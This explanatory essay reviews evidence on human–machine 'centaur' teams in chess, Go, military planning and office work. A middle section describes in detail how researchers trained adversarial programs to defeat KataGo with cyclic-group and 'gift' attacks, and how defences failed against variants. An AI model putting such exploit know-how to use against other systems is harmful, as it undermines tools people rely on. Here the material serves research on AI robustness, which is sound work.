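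For 12 weeks, the members played training games against an engine adjusted to their level. At critical moments, the program alerted them that a best move existed but did not reveal it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained the one they had missed. In one of the study's two conditions, members also had a button that revealed the best move on demand. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's description of the platform, this button was the only difference between the conditions.

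Players who trained without a button to request moves had learning gains of 64%, compared with 30% for those who had one. The gap remained in tests several weeks after training ended. Players with the button used it sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for a move every three or four turns. Several knew that this was bad for them, and one said the button would not win games against people later. Strong players overused it too, while those who enjoyed chess for its own sake showed somewhat more restraint.

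The loss was greatest when players asked for help with problems they could have solved with effort. They also completed fewer training games, so some of the gap may be due to the amount of practice rather than its quality. Both groups in the study received help from AI, so the results cannot show whether AI training was better than ordinary training.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* links the findings to "long-term human skill atrophy". The experiment did not show atrophy. Both groups improved, though players with the button improved more slowly.

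Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 players for more than five years on Lichess, a free chess site that offers engine analysis of finished games. Players who chose to use the analysis improved more, but they were also more motivated and skilled to begin with. After allowing for this, Riedl and Bogert found that the analysis had no average effect on learning. Stronger players used it more often and learned more from it, which widened the gap in skill.

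About 71% of these players analysed none of their first 50 games with the tool, and the average was 1.2 games. The result is therefore weak evidence about professionals, who study with programs as part of their work. Motivation could still distort the Go studies, because a professional who starts training harder may also start using a program more. Comparing players with their own earlier results does not remove that problem. Conscription is better evidence because it cut off access for motivated and unmotivated players alike.

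### More uniform openings

Professionals who learn from the same few programs tend to learn the same moves. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured this in professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. They counted how often players used each standard pattern, which they defined as the first eight alternating moves in one corner of the board.

Until 2017, each year's four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total. Their combined share then rose to 37%. The most common pattern of the new period had almost never occurred before, but soon accounted for 18.7%. The chance that two patterns picked at random were the same, calculated as the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about one in 200 to one in 20.

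The strongest players converged most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that top players can better understand moves that a program does not explain. In their other study, weaker professionals improved more, but the two results are compatible because weaker players had more bad moves to replace.

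This convergence is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding that professionals' games became more novel after AlphaGo, because players could still combine corner patterns in many ways. With only 20 patterns available for each of the four corners, there would be 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, before considering the order of moves. The convergence also supports the objection that tests based on new whole-board positions miss memorised corner play.

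Personal preference now has less influence on corner play, but this uniformity does not necessarily hurt the players. The programs rate the new patterns as fairer to both sides than the old ones. Professionals also spend less time on these patterns during a game and more on later positions that they cannot prepare.

Amateurs' chess has also become less varied. Riedl and Bogert used 42 major updates to Lichess as natural experiments and concluded that engine feedback caused this. A club player who follows an engine's advice may therefore play fewer openings without getting stronger.

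### Playing without the program

Lee Sedol, in an interview quoted by Shin and colleagues, said that AlphaGo made him "question human creativity" and wonder whether the moves he had known were right. Shin Jinseo called the programs' help limitless, but also said that players used to replay their games together and discuss where the mistakes were, and that the programs had made this "almost meaningless". Programs are better at finding mistakes, but joint reviews also required players to explain their moves to one another.

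Professionals' moves have improved even when they play without a program, but the improvement may depend on regular study. Players can forget memorised corner patterns, and they also have to keep up with new ones that opponents prepare.

The South Korean conscripts offer limited evidence of how long the gains last. Military service takes up to two years, so the professionals serving in early 2020 had enlisted in 2018 or later, after Leela Zero's release. Most had probably studied with a program before they lost access. If that learning had lasted, their moves should still have been better than those of players before 2017, but Shin, Kim and Kim found no significant improvement among soldiers in those months. The gains may have faded, or the soldiers may have played too few games for any gains to be detected. Comparing the same players just before enlistment, during service and after their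 return would help separate these explanations.

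## Positions that superhuman programs misjudge

The programs that Go professionals study with can badly misjudge positions that an amateur reads correctly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a program solely to beat KataGo.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

The attacking program trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, whereas KataGo had trained by playing against itself. The attacking program learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan for KataGo's likely errors instead of assuming best play. It started against weak early versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

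The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers stopped this by forbidding such passes. An attacker they then trained against the repaired program found a more serious flaw.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker set up a small group of its own, let KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones, and then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo misjudged the danger to these ring-shaped, or "cyclic", groups. For most of the game it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

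The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps, or "visits", per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. More search helped KataGo only slowly. The attacker won 41 of 50 games against a million visits per move and 36 of 50 against ten million, which takes over an hour a move on a high-end home computer. The attacker otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. No single Elo scale can describe these results, because KataGo easily beats those amateurs.

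### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the study's authors, learned the method from the attacker's game records and used it without computer help. On the public Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo unaffiliated with the researchers and the strongest program available there. He also won when it started with three, five and nine extra stones. A professional with nine extra stones would be almost certain to beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move.

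Shin Jinseo, by contrast, received a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo in July 2026. Guancha reports that he planned to avoid fights in the deciding game and won it mainly by securing territory. After his second game, Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) commented that strong players avoid fighting a program because they assume it has a follow-up ready. That assumption is usually right, but it would have been wrong in Pelrine's games, which he won because he knew one flaw in the program, not because he was stronger than Shin Jinseo.

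A program trained to attack KataGo had found that flaw. People had used KataGo as an opponent and study tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Pelrine then seems to have applied the idea to other programs more successfully than the attacker, which had trained only against KataGo and won just 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero.

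### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent and added new examples that online players had found. The original attacker won none of 50 games against an updated network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After the attacker was trained further, it used a variant of the same attack to win 47% of games against that network, with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

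In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this network judged the safety of groups by a local rule that failed for large ones.

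The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
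| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks were all variants of the ring attack. A human expert could reproduce several of them.

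The defences made attacks harder, and over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But each defence failed against small variations that people handle easily. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had some success with a network that alternates transformer and convolutional layers. On 24 of the original attacker's games, it cut their measure of the attack's success from 70% to 24%. However, they tested it against a known attack, and defences already block known attacks well.

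KataGo itself adopted transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of them against a newly trained attacker, and the earlier transformer's losses suggest they may also be vulnerable.

### Fortresses in chess

In a chess fortress, one side has far more material but cannot break through, so the game is a draw. In a well-known example devised by the physicist Roger Penrose, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and four pawns. Locked pawns shut in Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by moving the king from one light square to another, where the bishops can never attack it, but loses with any other first move.

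A person can see that nothing will change as long as White keeps doing this. An engine searches move by move, and at the end of each line Black still has an enormous material advantage, so the evaluation function usually scores the position as better for Black. The draw becomes explicit only when the 50-move rule applies, 100 plies later. With only two moves to consider at each turn, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) lines of that length, although an engine can merge lines that reach the same position.

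In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested a quickly trained version of AlphaZero on 53 puzzles that included fortresses and positions of Penrose's type. It solved 4%. When it could start its training games from these positions, without being given the answers, it solved 96%. Adjusting the counter for the 50-move rule in training raised this to 100%. But a version trained on one Penrose position and tested on another solved only 12%.

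People have composed or collected chess puzzles specifically to trick computers. Programs can learn to handle such positions, but they rarely arise in ordinary self-play.

Fortresses sometimes arise in games between engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer championship game in which Leela built one from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. Stockfish rated one position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A Leela-style transformer gave a draw a 76% chance in the same position and strongly favored the only move that held the draw.

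Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson in which the best Leela network failed to solve some fortresses after a million search steps. It did better when it had to consider several of its top moves and received guidance through the stages of the position. Crystal, a modified Stockfish, has code for detecting fortresses.

These results may not hold for the newest engines. Stockfish 19, which learned from a Leela network's scores, may have picked up some of Leela's ability to recognise fortresses.

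### Teams of varied engines

If engines misjudge different positions, a varied team of engines might solve more positions than any one of them. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten AlphaZero-style players in a single network and rewarded nine of them for placing their pieces differently from the rest. The tenth, usually the strongest, trained only to win.

On 200 hard puzzles from computer-chess enthusiasts, the team's members together found 15.8% more solutions than its tenth player alone. To benefit, however, the team had to pick the right member's answer. With a rule that picked based on the players' own search results, the gain was 9.2%. On the set with the fortresses, the members together found 4.4% more solutions, but the rule produced no gain. Shoresh and Loewenstein had the same difficulty with selection in their most unequal simulated centaurs, where only an oracle that could play out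 the games found the weaker partner's useful moves.

The varied team was also 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero in very fast games from lopsided openings. Choosing which player to use was easier there, because the researchers based the choice for each opening on the results of 499 other games that began the same way. A team facing an unfamiliar position has no such results to use.

### Recognising the error during play

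Pelrine was KataGo's opponent, so he could steer the game towards the program's flaw. Nakamura did something similar against the chess engine Rybka in 2008, when he closed the position, offered sacrifices and won after the engine pressed too hard. The human member of a centaur has less control. An engine's blind spot matters to the team only if the game reaches it, and the person must then reject the engine's move in time.

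In one of Pelrine's games against JBXKata005, a human partner might have been able to save the program. Pelrine had loosely surrounded the program's ring by move 133, and the ring was beyond saving by move 189. A partner who knew the pattern could have intervened on any of the program's 28 turns in between. The partner would not need to be a strong player, since Tseng and colleagues say even novices can easily learn the defence. But KataGo's evaluation would probably have remained confident, so the partner would have had to judge the board independently.

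A person can help with a fortress only by foreseeing it while the stronger side can still avoid it or the weaker side can still reach it. Once the position is locked, the result is the same whether or not the stronger side notices.

Such chances are probably rare in ordinary games, though their frequency is unclear. KataGo's developers had to add cyclic positions to its training by hand, and its users apparently overlooked the flaw for about three years. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, centaurs scored 0.057 points a game above an even result against engines. A person who gained that much from fortresses alone, at half a point each, would have to change the result of about one game in nine and lose nothing to false alarms.

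Less dramatic errors may be far more common. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites a study of awari, a board game for which researchers have computed perfect play. In that study, two leading programs that people had assumed were almost perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. But finding these errors required a database of perfect play, so they are weak evidence about what a person could have noticed during a game.

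Another engine could do some of the checking instead. In the game between Leela and Stockfish, comparing Stockfish's +7 with the transformer's prediction of a draw would have exposed the disagreement. A second engine helps less in Go, because cyclic attacks also succeed against Leela Zero, FineArt and several other strong programs.

A program trained to exploit a particular flaw in an engine might be better at checking that engine's judgment, even if it plays badly overall. Over 250 games, the attacker that exploited KataGo's early passes predicted a 98.6% win rate for itself and won 98.8% of the games. KataGo, playing without search, estimated its own chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move in every game.

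People can also help an engine correct itself by playing out a line on the board, as the freestyle teams did. According to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the program has had an experimental option since October 2025 that makes this more useful. If a user steps forward until KataGo finds a move it had missed and then steps back, the program becomes much more likely to find that move from the earlier position. The user still has to guess which line is worth exploring.

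## What has been argued from centaur chess about war and work

Economists, officials and military writers have drawn a general lesson from freestyle chess. Their argument has three steps:

1. In chess, a person working with an engine beats an engine alone.
2. Other important decisions are enough like chess.
3. People should therefore keep a part in those decisions, however good the machines become.

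The claim about chess was fairly accurate from 2005 to 2008. In 2014 centaurs had an edge of about 40 rating points, small enough to be chance, and in 2017 they had no measurable edge. The words "however good the machines become" therefore need support from outside chess, because the chess results are evidence against them. The word "should" needs support too, since tournament scores are irrelevant if a person belongs in a decision because someone must answer for it.

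### Cowen and Kasparov on the future of work

Tyler Cowen's *Average Is Over* (2013) treated freestyle chess as a preview of the labour market. It predicted that people who worked well with intelligent machines would prosper, while those who could not add to what the machines did would fall behind. The freestyle champions fitted this prediction, since several had modest chess ratings but great skill with engines. Cowen also doubted that the human edge in chess would last.

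His argument about pay can partly hold even without that edge. An employer may need someone to set up a machine, give it the right problem and deliver the result, even if that person never improves its decisions. But the argument then depends on how much attention machines need, and the chess results provide little evidence about that.

Kasparov made a similar case in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*. Black and Darken (2024) of the Naval Postgraduate School summarise his view that computers supplied calculation while people supplied strategy and intuition. As the programs improved, the person's job became "quality control", which meant checking that the engine's moves served the broader plan. Kasparov also suggested that the future of chess might depend on which combination of people, machines and interfaces played best.

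That last question compares teams only with other teams, not with a machine playing alone. Quality control also helps only if the person checking can recognise a faulty move. In 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky could not do so reliably even with Rybka 3, an engine then six years old.

### Centaur warfighting

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, brought the chess example into military planning while promoting the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to counter Russian and Chinese strength with new technology and new ways of organising forces. The Washington Times (2015) reported in April that the strategy called for adapting "three-play chess" to modern warfare. *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College* uses the same phrase, probably a mishearing of "freestyle" or "free-play", and names Cowen's book as Work's source. In that account, a person and a machine together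 "always" beat a machine, although Cowen had expressed doubt.

Work also used chess to reassure people. According to Defense News' *Human machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy* (2015), he brought it up just after acknowledging the fear of "killer robots" and of handing everything over to machines. He explained that in freestyle chess, the computer runs through the possibilities and the person uses them.

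In November 2015 Robert Work told an audience in California that the two amateurs' win in 2005 was a bigger deal than Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. According to the Defense Department's transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*, he also gave a reason that does not depend on chess, which is that automated systems learn from old data while a thinking adversary keeps changing strategy. His best example of collaboration was the F-35 fighter, which gathers and analyses data and displays the result in the pilot's helmet. This is augmentation, because the comparison is with a pilot who lacks the display, and nobody had compared a pilot using the display with an aircraft flying itself.

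Two days later Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) that human–machine teams are "the best in chess and they will be the best in combat as ...". By then the evidence for his claim about chess was already weak. His fuller case for "centaur warfighting" relied less on chess. He argued that machines react faster and handle more data, but people cope better with unexpected situations and can make moral judgements. One of his examples was C-RAM, an American gun system that can find and shoot down incoming rockets by itself. Army doctrine still requires an operator to approve each target, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly aircraft or troops.

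Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, told the same chess story in December but warned against counting on a lasting lead. He meant a lead over rival countries, not a team's lead over a machine. He expected authoritarian governments to distrust their own people and prefer full automation, and he bet that American forces would gain by keeping people central. Keeping people central brings no advantage if a machine alone does as well as a team.

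Black and Darken report that the Chinese military saw AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol as proof that AI could be applied to wargaming, and that China has since developed a wargaming program called AlphaWar. American writers, by contrast, continued to use centaur chess as a model. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (2022), by Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, applied advanced chess to military AI five years after an engine had won the last big event open to both centaurs and engines. Kasparov quoted the article on social media and reprinted it on his website. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* cites Scharre's analogy and holds that a human and a machine together play a better game than either could alone.

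### The same example as a warning

Other writers use chess to argue that the human role will be short-lived. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment by the writer Gwern Branwen, who called it "very irresponsible" of Cowen and others to encourage complacency. Branwen argued that nothing prevented engines from improving, so it should have been obvious that the human partner would soon become a liability. He estimated that the centaur era lasted "barely a decade" in chess and "a year at best" in Go.

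The chess estimate is reasonable if the era runs from the first freestyle events to about 2014. The estimate for Go is a guess, because no series of tournaments tested teams against programs alone. Branwen reasoned that a champion might have noticed the error that cost AlphaGo a game against Lee in 2016, but that a year later the program was too far ahead for a champion to help. The ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudged in 2022 show that a person could still have corrected a superhuman program, though seldom in an ordinary game. Branwen's comment offers only discouraging precedents, but the title of the repost claims that no human–machine combination will last more than ten years.

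A reader objected that such games do not easily generalise to the whole range of human work. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been the first to generalise from them, when it suited their argument. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but it does not answer the objection, because if games are a poor guide to other decisions, pessimists cannot rely on them either.

Scharre has changed his mind about chess. In the U.S. Army War College's *Conversations on Strategy Podcast* (2023), he said that engines had become so good that "the human just gets in the way". That claim is a little stronger than the evidence from 2017, when the human neither helped nor hurt measurably. Scharre also described Kasparov's newer idea of a "shepherd", who chooses the right AI system for each job and lets it do the work. A shepherd would have very little to do in chess, since anyone can look up which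 engine is strongest.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared programmers working with AI to centaur chess players. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, which summarizes a Business Insider report, he said on a podcast that engineers and AI together currently outperform either alone, but that this phase may be "very brief". He placed the equivalent phase in chess 15 to 20 years ago, roughly 2006 to 2011, which is consistent with the freestyle results.

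The comparison with chess fits some parts of software work better than others. A programmer can run code against tests, which give a result almost as clear as a chess score and let an AI practise without supervision. There is no such test for deciding what the software should do. Amodei's forecast is therefore most convincing for tasks that someone else has already specified.

### Minotaurs instead of centaurs

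Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, accept that people and machines will fight together but doubt that people will lead. A centaur has a human head on a horse's body, whereas a minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, so they use the minotaur to represent a team in which the machine decides and people carry out its decisions.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that machines will replace officers' decisions sooner than soldiers' physical work, because robots still struggle to cross mud or rubble, clear a building or load a weapon, while software is much better at combining reports from drones, satellites and cameras to rank targets. They point to Amazon's warehouses, where software directs workers to the items they must fetch, and to haulage, where algorithms set drivers' routes and monitor their speed.

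They then explain how advice could turn into command without anyone ordering the change. People tend to trust a machine too much once it has usually been right, which is known as automation bias. Suppose a headset marks someone as a threat, using sensor data that the soldier cannot see. Ignoring the warning would put comrades at risk, so it works like an order. By this reasoning, C-RAM, one of Scharre's examples of a centaur, may already be a minotaur if its operators rarely reject a target.

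Sparrow and Henschke give no figures for how often people refuse to follow the machine. In experiments, people rejected many of a model's correct answers when judging lies, but often adopted another model's wrong answers to questions on which that model was unsure. An operator may therefore defer when the machine is wrong and object when it is right. Both mistakes weaken the case for the centaur, though it becomes a minotaur only if the operator habitually defers.

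The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke are cautious about arguing from chess. They write that machines would already command better than people if war were only a matter of moving units on a screen. Machines are held back because it is hard to build simulations that represent weapons, terrain and local populations accurately. Sparrow and Henschke therefore expect better simulators to make real command more like a game.

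### Experiments that compare people, AI and teams

Outside games, researchers can test directly whether a person improves a machine's decisions. The main earlier baseline is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 results, and the team expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

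| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, in tasks of deciding | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |

The 95% interval for the main result runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so teams did significantly worse on average than their better member. If scores follow bell curves, a g of −0.23 means a randomly chosen team score would beat a randomly chosen score by the better member about 44% of the time.

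Two of the experiments show the pattern. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In the other, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to rely on it. The override calculation for chess is consistent with this explanation.

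The averages may be too pessimistic about skilled users, because many participants had little practice with the AI they used, unlike the best freestyle players. The comparison also slightly favours the better partner working alone, because that partner is chosen after both scores are known and luck affects which score is higher. Neither point changes the contrast between +0.46 when the human was stronger alone and −0.54 when the AI was, which suggests that synergy depends heavily on which partner is stronger. As machines improve, more tasks move from the first group to the second.

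Newer experiments give little sign that the problem has gone away. In the 2025 lie-detection study, people using the model were right 14 percentage points less often than the model alone. Straitouri and colleagues reported positive synergy, but their system achieves it by limiting people's options, which takes some of the decision away from them.

Most current forecasts about office work concern language models, but chess research offers little evidence on them. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 28 studies of language models, and none tested whether a person and a model together did better than either alone.

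### How far other decisions resemble games

In chess, the engine and its human partner both see the whole position. In other work, a person may know something that the machine has not been told, such as that a patient is frightened or a supplier is about to fail. This private knowledge can keep a person useful even beside a much better reasoner. It is the strongest reason to expect people to remain useful for longer outside games, though it weakens as people connect machines to more records and sensors.

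Hidden information does not by itself ensure that people remain useful alongside machines. Scharre notes that programs have reached human level or better at poker and at the computer games StarCraft II and Dota 2, in which players cannot see everything. Complexity does not ensure it either. Black and Darken point out that realistic combat simulations are far more complex than chess, which has about 10¹²⁰ possible games. But a harder problem is harder for people too, and their usefulness depends on whether they catch the machine's errors.

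Many decisions outside chess also let partners combine their answers, for example by averaging two estimates, whereas a centaur has to choose one move. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that a team's answer need not match either partner's. Suppose a planner and a model both estimate how long a project will take. The model's typical error is 10 days, the planner's is 30, and their errors are unrelated. An average that gives the planner's estimate a weight of 10% has a typical error of 9.5 days, which is better than the model alone. Equal weights would give a typical error of 15.8 days.

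In principle, this means a weak partner is always useful, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the model improves. If the model's error falls to 3 days, the best weight for the planner is about 1% and the gain is 0.5%. The gain also depends on the two making different mistakes. With typical errors of 10 days for the model and 30 for the planner, the planner stops helping once the correlation between their errors reaches one third.

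People also stay useful for longer in fields where machines can't easily practise, but only until someone builds a good enough simulator. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because the rules of chess are fixed and a game takes very little computation to simulate, whereas a war can't be fought over and over for practice. Black and Darken are working on one obstacle, the number of actions a program has to consider in a large battle. They plan to train agents in layers, with a manager for each group of three to five units and a commander above the managers, so that the program doesn't have to consider every action of every unit.

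The attacks on KataGo give some support to Work's argument about adversaries who change strategy, because a person who notices an unfamiliar kind of attack can be valuable in such a contest. But a program found KataGo's flaw, so programs can change strategy too.

Where decisions must be made very quickly, however, humans could stay useful for a shorter time than they did in chess. People need time to improve on a machine's choice, and an air-defence crew may have only seconds. Work defended human control but still wanted machines to respond by themselves to missile salvos and cyber attacks. Scharre expects the problem to spread, and told 80,000 Hours that over several decades the pace of war might exceed what people can manage.

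A missing score is different, because it can hide the point at which people stop being useful without keeping them useful. Suppose an official is right 70% of the time when free to overrule a system, and the system alone would be right 75% of the time. For that difference to reach two standard errors, an office would need about 640 decisions with the official free to overrule the system and as many by the system alone, all with known right answers. An office that makes 20 of each a year would need 32 years, and would have replaced the system many times by then. After a decision to go to war, or a choice between two careers, nobody learns what the alternative would have brought. As Ferrario and colleagues stress, researchers can measure synergy only afterwards and only against known answers, so nobody can use it to decide whom to trust in the case at hand.

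Small improvements in top-level chess are similarly hard to see, because better play can still end in a draw. Many other decisions have no such limit on the result, so a small human contribution can stay valuable for longer.

### Separate transitions for separate tasks

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggested in 2023 that there will be many AI transitions at different times, not just one. In each domain, people may be best at first, then enter a "cyborg" period when teams of people and machines beat either alone, and finally reach a period when the machine alone does as well as the team. Kulveit put correspondence chess in the last period and guessed that extra computing power could replace whatever the human partner still contributed.

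Kulveit's test is stricter than the usual test of synergy, because a person must add more than spending the same money on the machine would. An expert who improves an AI's results by 1% would pass the synergy test but fail Kulveit's if doubling the computing power improved them by 2% and cost less than the expert's salary.

Even within chess, machines took over different tasks at different times. Endgame tablebases made human judgment unnecessary in positions with few pieces, while people went on preparing openings for particular opponents. A job also consists of many tasks. Robert Sparrow, in the podcast with Scharre, expected machines to take over in space and under the sea long before they replaced infantry. If machines take over planning before lifting and carrying, as he and Henschke predict, people could still be needed for the work after losing their part in the decisions. Employment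 figures would then be evidence that people were still useful, but not of whether they still improved any decisions.

Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a moving boundary between the functions in which a team outperforms each of its members and those in which the stronger member does as well alone. The boundary depends on how strong each partner is, how they divide the work, and who has the final say. A person whose choices between moves only make the play worse might still help by setting objectives, selecting tools, or handling exceptions. On this view, the history of centaur chess is a series of changes in the human role rather than a single rise and fall.

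The evidence that these higher functions still produce synergy is weak. For the shift towards choosing and tuning engines, Ciancarini and Pareschi rely on Krakowski and colleagues, who compared centaurs with one another but not with their engines. A machine could also learn to select a tool, and the result is easy to score. Ciancarini and Pareschi present the boundary as an interpretation that future studies should test, and they did not use it to classify the 84 studies they reviewed. Setting objectives is harder to automate, but for a reason unrelated to skill.

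### Reasons for human control other than accuracy

The rules of chess set the aim as checkmate, but governments constantly argue about what a war is for and how many deaths would be too many. A machine's greater skill at reaching a goal does not show which goal to choose. Sparrow and Henschke therefore assume that elected leaders would set the war aims even if an AI served as the country's top general. People could keep that role permanently even if they never improved a tactical decision.

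Responsibility is another reason. If a machine sends a soldier into battle and the soldier dies, the parents will want to know whom to blame, and Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to settle on someone further up the chain of command. They also consider whether command by machines fails to respect soldiers as persons or subjects them to arbitrary power. They think both objections have some force, but human commanders also send people to their deaths for purposes the soldiers did not choose. They are left with a sense that giving a machine this authority would treat it as more important than the people it commands, and in their view, whether to do so depends on how one weighs that concern against winning battles and saving lives.

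Scharre makes the same distinction between kinds of decision. He would hand a task over to machines once they do it better if only accuracy and reliability matter, as perhaps in driving. For other decisions, he asks whether a person should decide even though a machine could. He now thinks people add nothing in chess, so his case for keeping them involved in war can no longer rest on the chess example he used in 2015.

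Average accuracy can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose a team raises accuracy from 90% to 93% for 900 people but lowers it from 90% to 75% for another 100. Overall accuracy rises to 91.2%, so the team would count as an improvement. Ferrario and colleagues note that comparing accuracy leaves out fairness, accountability, legal compliance and the effort of supervision, among other things. They would treat past synergy as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside these other standards.

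If a judge, doctor or officer who is kept in charge for such reasons overrules a better system too often, other people suffer the additional mistakes. Experiments like those in the meta-analysis can estimate how many mistakes this adds, and a society may decide to accept them. The person must then have the time, information and authority to refuse. An operator who has two seconds to approve a target, and has never rejected one, can be blamed for a decision they did not make.
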